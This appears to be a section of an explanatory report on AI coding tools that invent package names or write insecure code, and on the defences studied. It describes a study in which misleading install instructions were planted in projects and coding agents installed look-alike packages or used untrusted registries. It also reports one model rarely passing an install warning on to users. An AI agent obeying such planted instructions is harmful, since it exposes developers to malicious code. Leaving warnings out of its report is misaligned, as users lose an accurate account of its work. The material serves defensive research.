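Some training methods give good reason to expect errors to disappear. Companies can filter training data, for instance by removing pages that contain known scam addresses. They can also run the programs a model writes during training and reward the ones that work, a method known as execution feedback. A program that needs an invented package fails, so the model learns to avoid that package's name.

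Churilov notes that one method for reducing invented names uses the registry to decide which names are valid, so an attacker can get an invented name accepted as real by registering it.

Execution feedback does much less to prevent insecure code, because the unsafe customer search passes an ordinary test just as the safe one does. Training would also have to include attacks. Insecure patterns are also harder to filter out than known addresses, and outsiders can't check how well companies filter them because companies publish little about their training data.

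A feedback loop would be most likely to show in the weaknesses that persist in nearly every model, such as log injection. But human programmers also forget to remove line breaks from log entries, so models could have learnt the omission from human code alone. A company could test this by training two copies of a model, one of them with as much model-written code as possible replaced by older human code, and comparing how often each copy makes the mistake.

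## Which checks stop a bad practice from spreading?

An automatic check before installation can stop many wrong packages if it checks more than whether the package name exists, but none of the four coding tools in the newest test had one built in. Changes to the model make invented package names much rarer, and one method eliminates them from install commands, though a name that exists can still belong to an attacker. Insecure code is harder to stop. In the largest experiment, adding security requirements to the prompt cut scanner warnings by about a third, but nobody confirmed how many were real flaws.

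### Training the model to stop inventing names

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies for invented package names on two of the small open models from their 2024 study, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. For retrieval, they built a store of 65,000 statements about which questions each popular package could help answer, and added the five closest statements to every prompt. For self-refinement, they asked the model whether the packages it had just named were valid. If the reply was no, they had the model answer again, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on the 560,000 earlier answers left after they filtered out invented names. The table gives the share of package names that did not exist.

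| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-refinement | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-refinement hardly helped CodeLlama because the model classifies almost any package name as valid. Retrieval halved CodeLlama's rate of invented packages, but in *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found it unreliable on five small models from 2023 and 2024. With retrieval, the share of replies containing an invented package rose from 6.4% to 7.1% for Llama 3 and from 8.2% to 9.0% for Llama 3.1. The researchers suspect the retrieved text makes models overconfident.

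Fine-tuning reduced invented packages the most but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek Coder solved 51.4% of the problems in the HumanEval test before fine-tuning and 25.3% afterwards, a loss few developers would accept in return for fewer invented packages. CodeLlama fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. Liu and colleagues give different scores for the same models, with a similar loss for DeepSeek Coder (26.9 percentage points) but a much larger one for CodeLlama (14.0 points).

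In 2026, Spracklen and colleagues tried to avoid this damage with a method called adaptive unlearning. The model answers a set of prompts, and a program checks every package named in the answers against a copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes the valid names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping all other text close to what the model wrote before. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the cycle repeats.

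The part that suppresses invented names has a useful mathematical property. If *r* is the new probability of an invented name divided by its original probability, the penalty works out as

log(1 + *r*^β)

where β sets how sharply the penalty responds. As *r* approaches zero, so does the penalty, and training almost stops pushing on a name once the model rarely produces it. An older method, gradient ascent, has no such limit and can go on pushing until the model writes gibberish.

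Adaptive unlearning cut the rate of invented package names from 21.2% to 2.6% in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.8% to 6.1in one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on four programming tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. This is a much better trade-off than ordinary fine-tuning offers. However, the 40 prompts used to test for invented names were rewordings of the 20 training prompts, so the results don't show whether the models would also invent fewer packages for unrelated tasks.

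### Allowing only listed names

PackMonitor leaves the model as it is and restricts what it can write. It works in four steps:

1. Before the model runs, PackMonitor turns the list of PyPI packages (706,618 names in the experiments) into a map of every permitted spelling, character by character.
2. While the model writes, a parser follows the text. It ignores prose and ordinary code, and steps in only where package names follow "pip install" in a code block.
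3. For each token the model could write next, PackMonitor checks whether the name so far plus that token is still the beginning of at least one listed name. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. The model can end the name only where a listed name ends.

When it writes a package name, the model can choose only tokens that lead to a package on the list, even if another token is more probable. After "pip install opencv-", for example, it can continue with "python" because opencv-python is on the list.

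The five models invented between 3.3% and 8.4% of their package names without PackMonitor and none with it. PackMonitor made replies take 7% to 28% longer. Building the map takes more than four seconds, so PackMonitor builds it once and reloads it.

PackMonitor's score of zero follows from its design, which guarantees that a package exists but not that it suits the task. If the model starts to write an invented name, the restriction may push it towards a real package whose name begins the same way, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how often that package was the right one. They tested only "pip install" commands in chat replies, not imports, lists of requirements or agents' own work. Those commands appeared in just 7% of outputs in the 2024 study. PackMonitor left HumanEval scores unchanged, but those problems rarely call for an install command, so it would have had almost nothing to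 restrict.

Only whoever runs the model can apply this method, because it needs access to the token probabilities at every step. A developer who uses a company's model through an ordinary subscription can't add it.

### Looking a package up before installing it

Agents have an advantage over the models in these experiments because they can look up a package before they install it. In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 study for the security company Trend Micro, Park gave 100 web-development tasks to 11 models, then took the ten tasks that had produced the most invented package names and ran them by hand in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the models alone. Cursor, which Park had connected to a documentation service and live web search, did best but still invented a few.

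The halving probably overstates how much the lookup helped. Park chose the tasks on which the models had done worst, and some of those bad results will have been due to chance, so the models would tend to do better on a second run even without any lookup. The models tested are also well over a year old.

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested newer agents on a related problem. They put bad installation instructions into ordinary-looking Python projects and asked agents to set the projects up, without mentioning security. The bad names were look-alikes of real packages, not names that models invent. They tested nine combinations of model and harness across Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor. None of the four harnesses automatically checks a package's name, source or version before installing it, so catching a bad instruction depended on the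 model or on a person watching.

The agents caught obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run. They did less well with plausible variants of a real name, such as the same name without its hyphen. Cursor tried to install these variants in 28 of 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. Most agents also accepted an untrusted registry on the local computer when the instructions pointed to it, and they caught the problem in only 17 of 90 runs.

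In 68 of the 91 runs in which an agent ran an install command with a bad package name, the agent flagged the problem afterwards, when an attacker's code could already have run. This is a good reason to check names before installation rather than in a final review.

The harness made a large difference, but the better harness differed between tests. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted local registry in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 in Copilot CLI. When the untrusted registry was on the internet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed it in all ten runs in Claude Code and caught it in all ten in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf credit the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command and the second to Copilot's security instructions.

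Instructions to the agent helped only with the danger they named. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a vulnerable package in ten of ten runs when told to check every version against known vulnerabilities, up from two of ten. Instructions about package names and sources did not help with vulnerable versions. Bagmar and Saraf report that an ordinary program closes most of the gap by verifying a package's name, source and version before any of its code runs. It also checks every installation, whether or not the model requests a check.

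### A name fails the check until somebody registers it

The simplest lookup checks only whether a package exists. Until Eriksen registered the name react-codeshift, it would have correctly shown that there was no such package. After that, it would have passed his empty package, just as it would have passed a malicious one if an attacker had registered the name first.

Checking only that a package exists adds very little during installation. If nobody has registered the invented name, the installation would fail anyway, and once someone has, the check lets the package through. The check is more useful when someone writes or reviews a tutorial or skill file, because removing the name then keeps it out of text that agents may still be reading after an attacker registers it.

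Methods that change the model's output have the same weakness because they rely on a package list. PackMonitor will allow an attacker's package as soon as somebody refreshes the list, which Liu and colleagues recommend doing periodically. Adaptive unlearning would be worse, because it would train the model to produce the attacker's package name more often. Spracklen and colleagues therefore want developers to check the list for attackers' packages before training. A list of packages known to be good would be safer than a list of all packages, but somebody would have to maintain it, and it would also delay legitimate new packages.

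Once a package exists under an invented name, other evidence about the package can help catch it. Raj and Sahu combine a name lookup with a classifier that relies mostly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to GitHub. Their system flagged 179 names as invented, half of which already existed on PyPI. They describe those packages as squats or low-quality look-alikes that a simple lookup would have missed.

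That description is doubtful for most of them, because 54 of the 90 flags on existing packages were for names such as pil and skimage, which are the correct import names of Pillow and scikit-image. If the names came from import lines, the code was right and the flags were false alarms. Anyone who types the import name after "pip install" and gets a different package is still at risk. Raj and Sahu did not establish that any of the flagged packages was malicious.

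*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) attaches a probability to each warning so that a company can decide which warnings should block an installation and which should go to a person. A package that is less than 180 days old and names no author starts at 30%. The researchers chose this value by judgement, and it counts as much as having found three bad packages among ten. If reviewers then examine 20 such packages and find nothing wrong, the estimate falls to three in 30, or 10%.

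They tested the method on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. The 1,134 pieces written for ordinary benchmark tasks contained no invented imports. All 244 pieces with an invented import came from prompts that deliberately asked for obscure or made-up libraries. Churilov's five models, by contrast, invented 4% to 6% of their Python names. The difference shows how much any such rate depends on the prompts, since the benchmark used only 189 different ones and most of them called for mainstream libraries.

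The extra evidence produced ten warnings that a simple lookup would have missed, all about two new packages. Hillah and colleagues stress that both packages may be legitimate, and both names came from the prompts. The test therefore shows that a check can raise doubts about a package that exists, but not that it can identify an attacker's package.

### When a search confirms the mistake

Searching the web is a poor substitute for checking the package registry. An agent that searched for react-codeshift in early January 2026 could have found the command in more than 200 repositories and taken that as confirmation. But all of those instances were copies of a single mistake, which Eriksen traced to one commit.

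A search for a false name returns pages that repeat it and misses correct pages, because they don't mention it. The more often people and agents copy the error, the better supported it looks. Retrieval has the same problem if its store contains tutorials and repositories, but not if it contains only entries from an audited package list.

Search can also add mistakes. Park found that Cursor took terms from pages about JavaScript and used them as Python package names without checking PyPI. Search does help when correct pages appear alongside the false ones, as they did in the *Scam2Prompt* test.

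### Asking for secure code

Insecure patterns need other checks, and the easiest is to ask the agent for secure code. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested this on complete web applications. Claude Code and Codex CLI each built 100 applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. These included parameterised queries, properly hashed passwords, checks on who may see what, and no passwords in the source code. The same set of scanners then examined all 400 applications.

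| Average per application, or total | Plain prompt | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| Directly declared packages per application | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| High-severity findings in the application's own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about packages, total | 198 | 344 |

After adjusting for the tool, programming language and complexity, Andročec estimates a 35% reduction in findings (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%). The reduction was about the same for both tools. Most of it was in basic configuration errors, such as missing security headers and insecure cookie settings.

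The number of packages doubled because the agents treated the requirements as features to build. Many of the descriptions involved no user accounts, yet agents given the security paragraph often added login or session software. In 38 comparable pairs of JavaScript applications without user accounts, 36 of the applications built with the paragraph declared such a package, compared with 17 of those built without it. Each additional package also adds a name that the agent could get wrong and a publisher that has to be trusted.

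The additional high-severity warnings came from the choice of packages. All the warnings that came only from newly added packages traced back to bcrypt, connect-sqlite3 and sqlite3, which depend on older build tools. Twelve applications used only alternatives that do the same jobs without those tools, and they had no high-severity package warnings. The other 67 applications that needed packages for these jobs averaged 5.1 such warnings. Andročec suggests naming the preferred packages in the prompt. This is sensible but untested, because the agents in this experiment chose their own packages.

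The paragraph might help less in existing projects, which, unlike new applications, can contain bad examples for an agent to copy. Andročec cites SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for real projects. The best agent's solutions were secure only 11.8% of the time, and hints about vulnerabilities did not solve the problem. In the ETH Zurich experiments, a security reminder also did not cancel the effect of insecure code nearby.

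### Why a scanner finding is not yet a flaw

A scanner reports a finding when code or a server's reply matches one of its rules. The finding is an exploitable flaw only if an attacker can reach the weak point, control the relevant input and gain something by it. Andročec set aside 832 of 7,553 findings as probable artefacts of the test set-up, and did not confirm any of the remaining 6,721 as exploitable.

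Many findings are missing precautions, such as a page without a header that limits which scripts a browser may run. An attacker would still need a way to insert a script. A package warning may concern a build tool that runs once during installation and that website visitors cannot reach. Another 961 findings were informational.

Scanners also miss flaws, particularly those that depend on what the application is for. For example, no general rule can be used to determine whether the shop's customer page should let every employee see every customer's home address. The number of findings also depends on the choice of tools. Scans of source code and packages produced about seven findings per Python or JavaScript application and 0.6 per PHP application, largely because the PHP applications got no package scan.

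The one-third reduction is still a meaningful comparison because the same scanners checked both versions. But it doesn't measure how much the risk of a break-in fell, since twenty missing headers may matter less than one login page that allows SQL injection through a username like `admin' --`.

### Reviewing skill files and blocking names

Skill files need the same review as code. A reviewer who looked up each package in the React skill's commands would have found the mistake on the first day. Reviewers could also check who publishes the package and require a fixed version and a reason for options such as --no-verify. Leaving the whole review to a model seems risky, since the small model that Zhang and colleagues tested repaired none of the safety bypasses. Correcting the original file leaves most copies unchanged, so agents' harnesses would have to check the commands again before running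 them.

If a registry blocks an invented name, nobody can publish under it, and the bad command keeps failing harmlessly wherever it has been copied. A short blocklist of the names that all of Churilov's models invented would cover a large share of the invented mentions. But it would miss most invented names, and newer models may invent different ones.

A placeholder also stops attackers from registering the name, and anyone can publish one, as Eriksen did for react-codeshift. Unlike a block, however, a placeholder makes the name pass an existence check, and its safety depends on whoever controls the account. A placeholder held by the registry, like those npm put under names that had once hosted malware, avoids relying on an outside account.

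A waiting period makes an installer ignore any version published in, say, the past week. This gives researchers time to find malware and would help against a mass campaign like that of August 2026. It works less well against slopsquatting, because a model may keep generating the same invented name for months, so an attacker can publish a harmless-looking package and wait. The two young packages that Hillah and colleagues flagged were about two and five months old, so both would have passed a one-week wait. Waiting also delays security fixes unless developers make exceptions for them.

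Pinning a version makes the installer fetch exactly the version a project has recorded. If the project also records a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, the installer can detect whether the file has changed. This prevents the owner of a package from sending new code to everyone who runs an old command. It doesn't help if the first version was malicious, and it can preserve a known vulnerability. Bagmar and Saraf pinned ten popular packages to vulnerable versions, and coding agents installed them in all 270 runs. The npm installer prints a warning about such packages only after installing them. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that warning on to the user in all 20 tests, while GPT-5.5 did so in one.

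If all these measures fail, isolation can limit the damage. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, a summary of Park's research, recommends running AI-suggested installations in a disposable environment with restricted network access and having a person approve unfamiliar packages. Isolation doesn't stop a bad command from spreading, but it can keep the package that the command installs away from a developer's passwords and keys. It doesn't protect against an insecure query, which does its harm when the finished page is in use.

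### Why an insecure pattern is harder to check

A program can determine in a fraction of a second whether a package existed on a given day. Deciding whether to trust an existing package takes more judgement, but its age, publisher and contents can be inspected. The existence check works for every package in every project, so a company can build it into its tools once.

The unsafe customer search passes the project's ordinary tests, so to catch it, somebody has to add a test that enters `' OR '1'='1` and confirms that the page does not return every customer. After that, any agent's change to the page has to pass the test, even if the agent copied its query from a bad example. But the test protects only that page against that kind of attack, and the developer has to think of the attack first.
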